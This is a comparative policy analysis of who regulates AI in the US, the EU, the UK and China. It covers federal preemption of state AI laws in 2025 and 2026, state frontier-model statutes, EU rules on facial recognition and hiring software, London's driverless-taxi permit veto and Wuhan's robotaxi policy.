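An Illinois bill, HB 5221, would make the regulation of how companies process personal data "an exclusive power and function of the State" and expressly deny that power to home rule cities. The wording is explicit because Illinois's constitution lets home rule cities exercise most powers alongside the state unless the legislature specifically says otherwise.

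LSSC classifies the Illinois bill as overriding all local regulation of AI, but the clause it quotes covers only personal data. That clause would probably still stop Chicago from copying Portland's ban on facial recognition in shops or New York City's bias audits, because face scans and job applications are personal data. The city might still be able to decide where driverless taxis stop. A New Hampshire bill to override local AI regulation had failed by April.

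Three other bills, one in Georgia and two in Florida, would stop local governments from dealing with AI systems that foreign entities own or control. Both Florida bills failed. The three bills would limit what a city may buy, which is where cities otherwise have the most freedom. They also contain privacy protections that LSSC supports.

States that regulate AI strictly also override their cities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risk from advanced models, overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of that year. Cities lost little as a result, because a catastrophe could harm people anywhere and city councils have no special knowledge of how to prevent one. Under Oates's guideline, the decision would also belong above city level.

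### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and city AI regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the moratorium would have stopped states and municipalities from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI, though people disputed its exact scope. It covered automated decision systems by name, so it would clearly have blocked New York City's hiring law. Portland's rule on businesses would also have been at risk.

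As opposition grew, the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and tied it to new broadband funding for the states. They also added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws that treat AI like any other technology. A rejected job applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, but New York City could not have required an audit.

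The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that national politicians don't consistently put competitiveness ahead of local harms. But some senators may have objected mainly because there were no national rules to replace the state ones, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 wanted states to stay in charge.

The moratorium's supporters said Congress would write a national framework later. Bullock doubts this would have worked, because removing state laws first would have reduced the pressure on Congress to act. That seems right, because a company facing several state laws has a reason to accept a national law that replaces them, and it loses that reason if Congress removes the state laws first.

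In November 2025, Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and that failed as well.

### The executive order and its tools

President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and on 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this one directed agencies to use powers they already had.

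| Tool | What the order called for | Position in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court | Task force set up in January; it had joined one case |
| Funding | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and makes those states ineligible for certain broadband money | Neither the list nor the funding notice had appeared |
| Disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national standard that would displace state ones | Waiting for the Commerce Department's list |
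| Consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission explains when national law on deception displaces state AI laws | No statement, more than two months after the deadline |

Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, describes the delays in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He thinks national oversight of AI has a firm basis in law, so his account of the administration's poor progress is fairly credible.

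The task force's one success was in Colorado, where xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as a win for the administration, but it is a weak precedent because the state had already agreed not to enforce the law and the legislature replaced it soon afterwards. Jung also notes that the department relied on a private company to bring the case and would find it harder to sue on its own.

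Lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. The order directs the department to look for laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court has narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause, which makes such cases harder to win.

The threat to funding could influence more states at once, but it also has a legal weakness. The Supreme Court requires conditions on national grants to be clear from the statute and related to the programme's purpose. Congress created the broadband programme to connect homes to the internet, which seems to have little to do with a state's rules on hiring software. A state that needs the money might still give in before a court decides.

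### What the White House would leave to the states

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the framework that the order had called for. It is a set of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states three areas:

- general laws that also apply to AI, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and children
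- zoning, which determines where companies can build data centres
- the state's own use of AI, for instance in policing and schools

San Francisco's facial recognition ban would be fairly safe under the third exception, at least if Congress extended it to cities. New York City's hiring law would be in more danger, because the framework also recommends that states not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be legal without it. An employer can rank applicants by hand without an audit, so a company could argue that requiring an audit for software is an undue burden. Waymo could make the same argument against a city that required a paid monitor in each driverless taxi.

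The framework would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, which it treats as an interstate activity with consequences for foreign policy and security. It would protect developers from state penalties when someone else uses their models illegally.

Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft that would override state laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models. It would also let state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective designs. Preemption could therefore free a company from state safety rules but still expose it to more lawsuits than before.

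Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed a bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a national testing body, a basis in statute and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let the agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and implicitly displace state law. The argument is weak because voluntary advice falls far short of the thorough regulation that usually leads courts to find field preemption.

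### Congress moves from a ceiling to a floor

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a much narrower proposal than the moratorium on 4 June 2026. The preemption clause in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, would have barred states and their "political subdivisions" for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Development meant everything a company does before it makes a model available, including training it and deciding whether it is safe to release.

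The draft did not override state laws on the use of AI after release, so it would have had little effect on driverless taxi permits, facial recognition bans or hiring laws. The clause protecting laws on use mentioned only a "State", but under the Supreme Court's tow truck ruling it would probably have protected city ordinances too.

In exchange, the draft would have required large developers nationwide to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. State attorneys general could have requested the reports and sued for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The preemption and the main national requirements would both have expired after three years.

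Members of a House commission on AI still objected to the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Commission co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced all efforts to override the states. The AI company Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Their FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would have displaced state and local duties only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports, all of which the bill covered. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, refers to "new" state obligations but lists three existing laws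 as targets, so it is unclear what would have happened to those laws.

Timing was another difficulty. In a statement on Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest national proposal so far. But it asked Congress not to displace state laws until their national replacements were ready. Commerce Department officials would have needed months to write the rules and license auditors, and companies might have faced no binding rules in the meantime.

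Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

By 4 December 2026, the leading federal proposals would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. Each would set minimum standards that states could exceed and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

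| Proposal | State and local law it would displace | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws that single out AI | Removed by the Senate |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens", and all regulation of AI development | Recommendations only |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
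| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers about catastrophic risk | Revised by Trahan |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | Not passed |

Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes a broad federal ceiling on state AI rules less likely, though President Trump could veto a federal floor, which would set minimum rules that states could exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

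### When Congress replaced state rules and when it only removed them

Congress has usually put a national rule in place of the state rules it displaced.

| Subject | Year | What Congress displaced or took over | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1935 | Wholesale sales between states | A national regulator |
| Air safety | 1958 | Control of airspace | One set of national flight rules |
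| Medical devices | 1976 | State requirements that differed from national ones | Detailed national regulation |
| Airlines | 1978 | Fares, routes and services | Little, since Congress cut its own rules too |
| Nutrition labels | 1990 | State labelling rules | Strict national rules that states could enforce |

Airlines are the main exception in the table, and Bullock uses them to argue that removing rules can be sensible. By 1978, governments had regulated aviation for decades, and Congress had concluded that competition would serve passengers better than state or national control of fares. Congress removed only a narrow category of state law, so states could still decide who paid for damaged luggage and how land near airports could be used. A moratorium comparable to the AI one would have cancelled nearly every state law about aeroplanes.

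The Supreme Court also limits how Congress can override state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, it held that Congress can't order states not to legislate, and that a preempting statute must regulate private parties. Fu and Phillips-Robins read this as requiring Congress to create some kind of national scheme. The 1978 airline law, for example, is valid because it gives airlines a right to set their own fares. If the AI moratorium had passed, states would probably have used *Murphy* to challenge it.

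The division of authority over electricity took much longer to settle. Cities regulated the industry first, when power plants could serve customers only a few miles away. States began to take over in 1907 as transmission improved. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines, so nobody could regulate those sales until Congress acted. States kept the authority to regulate local retail sales. Bullock points out that if Congress had barred states from regulating electricity in its early years, national officials would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

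These histories are a reason to wait until officials know which state rules cause trouble. But AI is developing much faster than electricity did, and a model can reach every state on the day of its release, so waiting decades to divide authority would be unwise. Bullock's own suggestion, to preempt narrow categories for about two years at a time, accounts for this speed, since ChatGPT was only about three years old when he wrote.

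### The case for uniform rules and the evidence on cost

Supporters of national preemption mostly argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow. Startups fear that compliance costs could bankrupt them before they make a profit. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released a statement in which Rep. Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, praised its "clear, uniform" standards and contrasted them with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

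There is little measured evidence of what state AI laws cost. The best-known figure in the wider debate is a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that fifty different state privacy laws could cost firms between $98 billion and $112 billion a year in complying with laws outside their own states. The projection assumed that every state would pass a law, but fewer than half had done so by 2025. It is also a poor guide to the cost of AI laws, because privacy law affects almost any business with a customer list, while the laws on advanced models cover a handful of developers.

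The number of laws is a poor guide to the cost of complying with them. A patchwork of state laws costs more than a single strict rule only when one action can't satisfy every state. California gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though the second law means some legal advice and an extra form.

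Both states also exempt small companies from the main duties. New York's apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If complying cost such a company $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be less than 1% of its revenue, which is annoying but unlikely to threaten its survival.

Laws on the use of AI probably cause more trouble than laws on model development. A company that sells hiring software nationally has to help its customers with a public audit in New York City, four years of records in California and, from 2027, plain-language explanations in Colorado. No single document satisfies all three requirements, and many of the customers are much smaller than an AI developer. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have displaced laws on model development but left laws on use in place, so it offered the least relief where compliance costs are probably highest.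 Researchers could measure those costs by comparing what vendors spent before and after a second state passed a law.

Kevin Frazier's argument that one state shouldn't govern people in another was a better case for the draft, but it is weak against laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans.

Competition with China is the hardest argument to assess. The June draft described AI development as a matter of "international competitiveness requiring uniform Federal oversight", and the White House wants to stop states from acting against its strategy for global dominance. The argument depends on state laws slowing American developers significantly. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and developers would have every reason to publicise any model it delayed. A strict state licensing rule could cause serious delay, but so could a national one. Fu and Phillips-Robins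 warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say has happened with nuclear power and medicines.

### The case for state and local power

The strongest reason to keep state laws is that nothing has replaced them. In December 2026, a year after the executive order, Congress still had not passed a statute on catastrophic risk from advanced models. Someone can want a national law and still oppose removing the state laws before it exists.

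States can also correct their mistakes fairly quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its broad AI act before the act took effect. A bad national law would affect the whole country, and opponents could block a fix in the Senate. But Congress can move quickly, as it did on Vermont's food labels.

Other governments can learn from state laws even when those laws fail. Bullock observes that complaints about Colorado's act did a lot to build support for national preemption. The national draft of June 2026 took its 15-day deadline for incident reports from California's law, and AVERI noted that the July bill built on state regulations in many ways. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had fewer examples to copy or avoid.

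Local knowledge is a good reason to let lower levels of government regulate how AI is used, but not how models are developed. San Diego's officials know where a stalled car would block a trolley, but they are unlikely to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Most state agencies don't know either.

### State laws on advanced models

Three states nevertheless took up this danger before Congress did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large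 developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws address a very diffuse harm, because the victims could live anywhere and nobody can identify them in advance. The July FRONTIER Act, on the same subject, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might help to create a weapon, commit a serious crime without human oversight or escape its developer's control.

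This contradicts the claim that lower levels of government focus mainly on concentrated harms. State legislators had no local group of victims to protect, while the companies that would bear the costs were few, rich and well organised. James Q. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics.

The idea that governments count only their own residents is a somewhat better explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety law prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, spread evenly across the country. California, with about 12% of the population, gains $120 million, while Illinois, with less than 4%, gains under $40 million. But California also has more to lose from a costly rule, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Illinois can require audits while companies based elsewhere pay for most of them.

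The laws fit this pattern. California, which has the most to lose, gives companies the longest deadline for reports and, unlike Illinois, doesn't require audits. Its governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 before signing SB 53. But three laws are too few to prove the point, and the order in which they passed would explain the differences equally well. California legislated first, so New York and Illinois could see that the industry had survived before they asked for more.

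Party affiliation may also explain part of the pattern. Democrats governed all three states, and a Republican president issued the executive order. But Republicans joined the 99–1 vote, and a Republican is backing the SAFE AI Act, which is stricter than any of the state laws.

The hypothesis fits the national government best in 2025, when the House and the president tried to remove state AI laws, citing innovation and competitiveness. It fits less well by the end of 2026, because the White House's AI task force has given developers of advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

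## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China divide the same decisions

The American cases alone can't show whether cities and national governments weigh harms differently because of their level or because of American institutions. An American city gets its powers from its state, and a state can act on AI whenever Congress hasn't. The European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and China divide the same decisions differently. If the level of government explains the difference in how harms are weighed, their central authorities should still favour diffuse benefits and their local ones should still focus on concentrated harms.

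### Police facial recognition in the European Union

The EU makes law for 27 countries, and its regulations override conflicting national law much as acts of Congress override state law. Since February 2025, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies only if a system identifies people at a distance without their involvement, does so almost instantly, operates in a place open to the public, and serves law enforcement. The ban doesn't cover a gate that checks a traveller's face against their own passport, or a supermarket that scans for shoplifters on its own account, although EU privacy law separately restricts the supermarket's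 scanning. Portland is stricter on this point because it bans facial recognition in shops.

The exceptions cover:

- searches for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can't use any of these exceptions until their country passes a law allowing it. Suppose a country has done so, and its police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then approve the scanning for a limited time and place. In an emergency, police can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately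 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the police must notify two national regulators. New Orleans's live watch-list alerts would have had little chance of meeting these conditions.

A member state can refuse all three exceptions but can't add a fourth, so in American terms the rule is a floor. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, says a country could also extend the ban to private companies. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* quotes an expert who expected some fragmentation because each country chooses its own exceptions.

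This part of the Act contradicts the common explanation. The European Commission's guidelines justify the prohibition partly by the "feeling of constant surveillance", a very diffuse harm. The highest level of government restricted the technology partly because of that harm, and let lower levels decide whether catching serious criminals justified an exception.

But politicians at the EU level disagreed. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, backed a complete ban on live use in 2023. National governments, which are responsible for the police, insisted on the exceptions. Police interest in the technology seems to matter at whichever level of government oversees the police.

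The Act doesn't ban facial recognition searches of stored photographs after a crime, the kind of search that led to the known wrongful arrests in America. It will require authorisation for some of these searches, but not when police are first identifying a suspect from evidence of the crime, as Detroit's police were in the Williams case. The Massachusetts rule on court orders is stricter. From December 2027, the Act will also forbid police to act against someone based only on the software's output.

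### Hiring software under the AI Act

The AI Act classes hiring software, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, as "high-risk", so employers may use it only under certain conditions. Vendors must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that they are using it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role.

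Employers in New York City can avoid Local Law 144 by giving a software score less weight. The EU exempts software that doesn't materially influence a decision, but not if it profiles people, as most tools that score candidates do. Unlike New York City, the EU also requires a vendor that claims the exemption to write down its reasoning and show it to regulators on request.

The EU doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios. Employers would struggle to calculate them for ethnic groups anyway, because European privacy law tightly restricts the use of ethnicity data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets employers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

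The Act mostly limits what member states can require of vendors. Its first recital, part of the explanatory preamble, rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises the restriction. A country that required every vendor to publish an audit like New York City's would probably exceed what the Act allows. Countries have more freedom over employers, because the Act lets them keep or pass laws that protect workers better. It is less clear that this helps job applicants, who don't yet work for the employer.

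| Subject | What a member state may do |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban it completely, or allow some or all of the three exceptions |
| Police searches of stored photographs | Restrict them further than the Act does |
| Vendors of hiring software | Add little or nothing to the Act's duties |
| Employers' use of AI on their workers | Give workers more protection |

Employees sometimes have a say as well. *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the Act leaves in place employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers about AI. In Germany, a works council, which a firm's employees elect, must agree to any guidelines for selecting staff, even if the employer used AI to draw them up. No American city or state in the cases covered here gives employees that power.

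National regulators do most of the enforcement. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. An unrelated employer that uses the system still answers to its national regulator. Countries set the penalties within limits in the Act. For breaches of the hiring duties, the limit is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

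These hiring duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national regulators, which had made compliance more expensive than they expected.

The delay may matter less than the exemption for older products. If a vendor sells a hiring tool before the new date, later sales of the same model are exempt from the duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A private employer could therefore use an unaltered 2027 product for years. Most software changes often, so the exemption may end by itself, but vendors have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

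The same institutions restricted live surveillance in 2024 but, citing the burden on business, postponed protection for job applicants in 2026. The level of government was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. The interests at stake are a better explanation, since thousands of employers and vendors gain from the delay, while the job applicants who lose from it are unorganised.

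### A local veto inside a British national scheme

The British Parliament can change a city's powers at any time, so British cities are legally weaker than most American ones. Yet under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the national government can't issue a permit for a driverless taxi-like service without the consent of every local taxi licensing authority in the area. San Francisco never had this power over driverless taxis. In London the licensing authority is Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the mayor.

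The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes how an application should proceed in England:

1. The company discusses its plans with the licensing authority.
2. It applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which handles permits for the transport secretary.
3. The DVSA asks the licensing authority for consent.
4. The authority has six weeks to answer yes or no.
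5. If the answer is yes, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit, and then monitors the service.

A separate national body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, judges whether the car can drive itself safely. The licensing authority doesn't have to consider this, but the Act doesn't limit the reasons it can give for refusing. The guidance suggests looking at fleet size, hours, pick-up points, local transport plans and what the cars do between trips. TfL could probably refuse a service because of its effect on taxi drivers' incomes, which no official in California's permit process considers. A court could overturn an irrational refusal, but the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal.

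The veto has two weaknesses. If the authority doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The authority must also accept or reject the application as submitted, so it has to negotiate any changes before the DVSA makes its formal request.

Those negotiations could still achieve a lot. The guidance tells the DVSA not to change the service after the authority has consented to it. If a company's application specified 100 cars that stayed out of the centre at rush hour, TfL's consent would cover only that service. San Francisco asked California for similar limits in 2023 but had nothing to offer in return.

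A service that crosses licensing boundaries needs every authority's consent, so one authority's refusal can affect its neighbours. TfL licenses taxis for the whole of London, so only its consent is needed there. In Greater Manchester, ten boroughs have traditionally licensed taxis separately, and a single borough could block a service across the whole city region or force the company to drive around that borough. The government doesn't expect any pilot to cross a boundary, so it hasn't had to solve this problem yet.

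### The London pilots of 2026

In June 2025 the government brought forward the permit scheme so that small driverless services could start in spring 2026, ahead of the full Act in the second half of 2027. The scheme opened on 15 May 2026. *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) reports that by mid-October no operator had formally applied to run a driverless service in London. So TfL had not needed to use its veto.

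On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in 12 self-driving cars with people at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the companies avoided the new permits by using TfL's ordinary licences for private hire vehicles, the pre-booked cars that Uber normally provides. Those licences require a licensed driver in the seat who stays legally responsible for the journey. Minneapolis's council wanted to make a similar arrangement compulsory. The 12 cars share the app with 45,000 licensed drivers, so they do not immediately threaten anyone's income.

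Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, reports that anonymous sources blamed the missed spring target on TfL for not producing guidelines on consent, but also attributes the delay to technical problems and political infighting. A company could legally have applied without the guidelines, and the law would have treated six weeks of silence from TfL as consent. The companies may have preferred to wait because a refusal ends the application. Waymo has said it is ready to "earn" London's consent, and it has no comparable reason to win over San Francisco.

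The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for Transport for London (TfL) to have more power. The Assembly is elected to scrutinise the mayor. Its committee doubted that safety results from American cities would hold in London, partly because of evidence from Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief. Waymo has a strong American record on injuries, but it's fair to ask for British evidence. Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. Members also raised concerns about congestion, wheelchair access, emergency crews and the safety of passengers who are assaulted or fall ill in a driverless car.

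Christine Calderato, strategy director at Transport for London (TfL), told the committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". This is a serious gap, because the worst problems in San Francisco appeared after the permits were granted. Pilot permits will last only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*, which limits the damage if a permit is wrongly granted.

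The arguments in London fit the common explanation fairly well. Mayor Sadiq Khan has raised the possibility of capping driverless taxis because of concerns about congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The government's transport department emphasises thousands of jobs and billions of pounds for the economy by 2035. Khan and the government are both Labour, so party affiliation can't explain the disagreement.

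Two details complicate this. Dirty air and traffic jams affect nearly all Londoners, so only the drivers' losses count as a concentrated harm. The national government's position also seems to have shifted. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as enthusiastic and its successor under Andy Burnham as uneasy about the pace. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, may have brought a mayor's view of the question to national office.

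In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners in June 2026, 42% opposed driverless passenger services and 29% supported them, so Khan may simply be following local opinion. In December the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called for research into using the technology for public transport, a use that neither the companies nor the permit scheme had prioritised.

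Unlike San Francisco, a British city council can't ban police facial recognition, because it doesn't control the police. England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and each chief constable decides whether to use the technology, within general laws on privacy and equality and national guidance from the College of Policing, the profession's standards body. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling led to clearer guidance but not a ban. The national government has since paid for vans that carry the technology, and in December 2025 it began consulting on a dedicated law. Residents can influence their force only indirectly, through the elected commissioner or mayor who oversees it.

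### Chinese cities as promoters

China's central government can overrule any city, but cities licensed driverless taxis before there were national rules for them. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave the technology company Baidu the country's first permits to charge for rides with only passengers in the car, although national traffic law was written on the assumption that every car had a driver.

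Shenzhen went further that month with its own regulations on self-driving cars. As a special economic zone, it can depart from some national laws to experiment. Its regulations allow cars with no driver on roads that the city's traffic police designate. If a driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

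National ministries followed in late 2023. The transport ministry's guidelines allow a taxi to run with only remote supervision if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote operator for every three cars. China therefore also requires local consent, though a city such as Wuhan is more likely to seek the cars than resist them.

Wuhan has a large car industry and wants to keep it as cars come to rely more on computers. Baidu started its robotaxi service there with a small zone and limited hours, and by mid-2024 it had several hundred cars in the city. If Wuhan had been slow to issue permits, Baidu could have taken its cars, engineers and spending to a rival city. Taxi drivers also can't vote local officials out, and the superiors who decide those officials' promotions reward growth.

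In June 2024 a Wuhan taxi company petitioned the city to restrict driverless taxis, complaining that some of its drivers had given up their cars since April. Baidu's heavily discounted fares made the competition worse. The dispute drew national attention that July, but the city kept the service running, and its new regulations to promote self-driving cars took effect in March 2025. The drivers had public sympathy, but China doesn't allow independent unions, so they had no organisation that could bargain for them.

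Under the approval rule described earlier, Wuhan gave the drivers' losses little weight and added a large local benefit from investment. The theory of competition for investment fits this case much better than the common explanation, which predicts the opposite. Riders also liked the cheap fares, so the city may have pleased more residents than it upset.

China's central government has tended to step in after accidents. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using its driver-assistance system shortly before the crash. Within three weeks the industry ministry called in carmakers, warned them against exaggerating what such systems could do, and told them to test software updates properly before sending them to customers' cars. These were private cars with drivers, so the episode is only indirect evidence about driverless taxis. Beijing also promotes AI as a national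 priority and would not want accidents to turn the public against the technology.

### Wu's techno-federalism

The lawyer Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that China and the United States are becoming more alike. Both have fragmented AI rules, and in both the technology industry acts as a third regulator beside the central and local governments. Wu says companies gain this influence because officials need their products and expertise, and because companies can exploit local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions. Wu's Chinese examples include digital platforms that share the work of local regulators and private firms that help automate courts.

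The spread of driverless taxis supports part of this argument. Baidu expanded in cities that welcomed it, but the cities where Waymo expanded couldn't refuse it. Waymo also supplies much of the safety evidence officials use to judge it.

Calling the industry a regulator is less convincing. A company that chooses a friendly city is using an investor's ordinary bargaining power, and California's DMV could still order Waymo off the freeways. The theory also doesn't easily explain why several rich companies and a supportive national government had failed to get a driverless taxi into service in London by October 2026.

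The likeness between the two countries has limits. Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who describes how Chinese officials develop local policy models while top leaders decide which ones spread. An American state can keep an experiment that Washington dislikes unless Congress or a court stops it, whereas a Chinese city can experiment only as long as the central government approves.

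### Who can say no, on what grounds and when

| Decision | Who can say no | On what grounds | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live facial recognition by police | National legislature | Any | Before police can use it at all |
| | Judge or independent authority | The use is unnecessary or disproportionate | Before each use, or soon after it starts in an emergency |
| EU, hiring software (from December 2027) | National regulator, or sometimes the AI Office | The vendor or employer broke its duties | Mostly after the product is on sale |
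| UK, driverless taxis | Vehicle Certification Agency | The car can't drive itself safely | Before the permit |
| | Local licensing authority | Any rational ground, in writing | Once, within six weeks |
| | DVSA | Safety or a breach of the permit, among others | Before the permit and throughout its life |
| China, driverless taxis | City government | Safety, or the city's own plans for its roads and industry | Before and during operation |
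| | Central ministries | Safety or national policy | At any time |

London has a stronger veto over driverless taxis than any American city where they operate, and Parliament created it with an ordinary statute. An American state could do the same for its cities, so San Francisco's weak position was California's choice.

The timing of a veto affects how a government uses it. Under the British scheme, TfL has to decide before it has seen driverless taxis operate in London, and it can't reverse its decision if the cars start blocking ambulances. A cautious authority has good reason to refuse. The London Assembly's committee wants TfL to be able to issue permits, withdraw them and limit the size of fleets once the full Act is in force. With those powers, TfL could more safely approve a small fleet and see how it performed.
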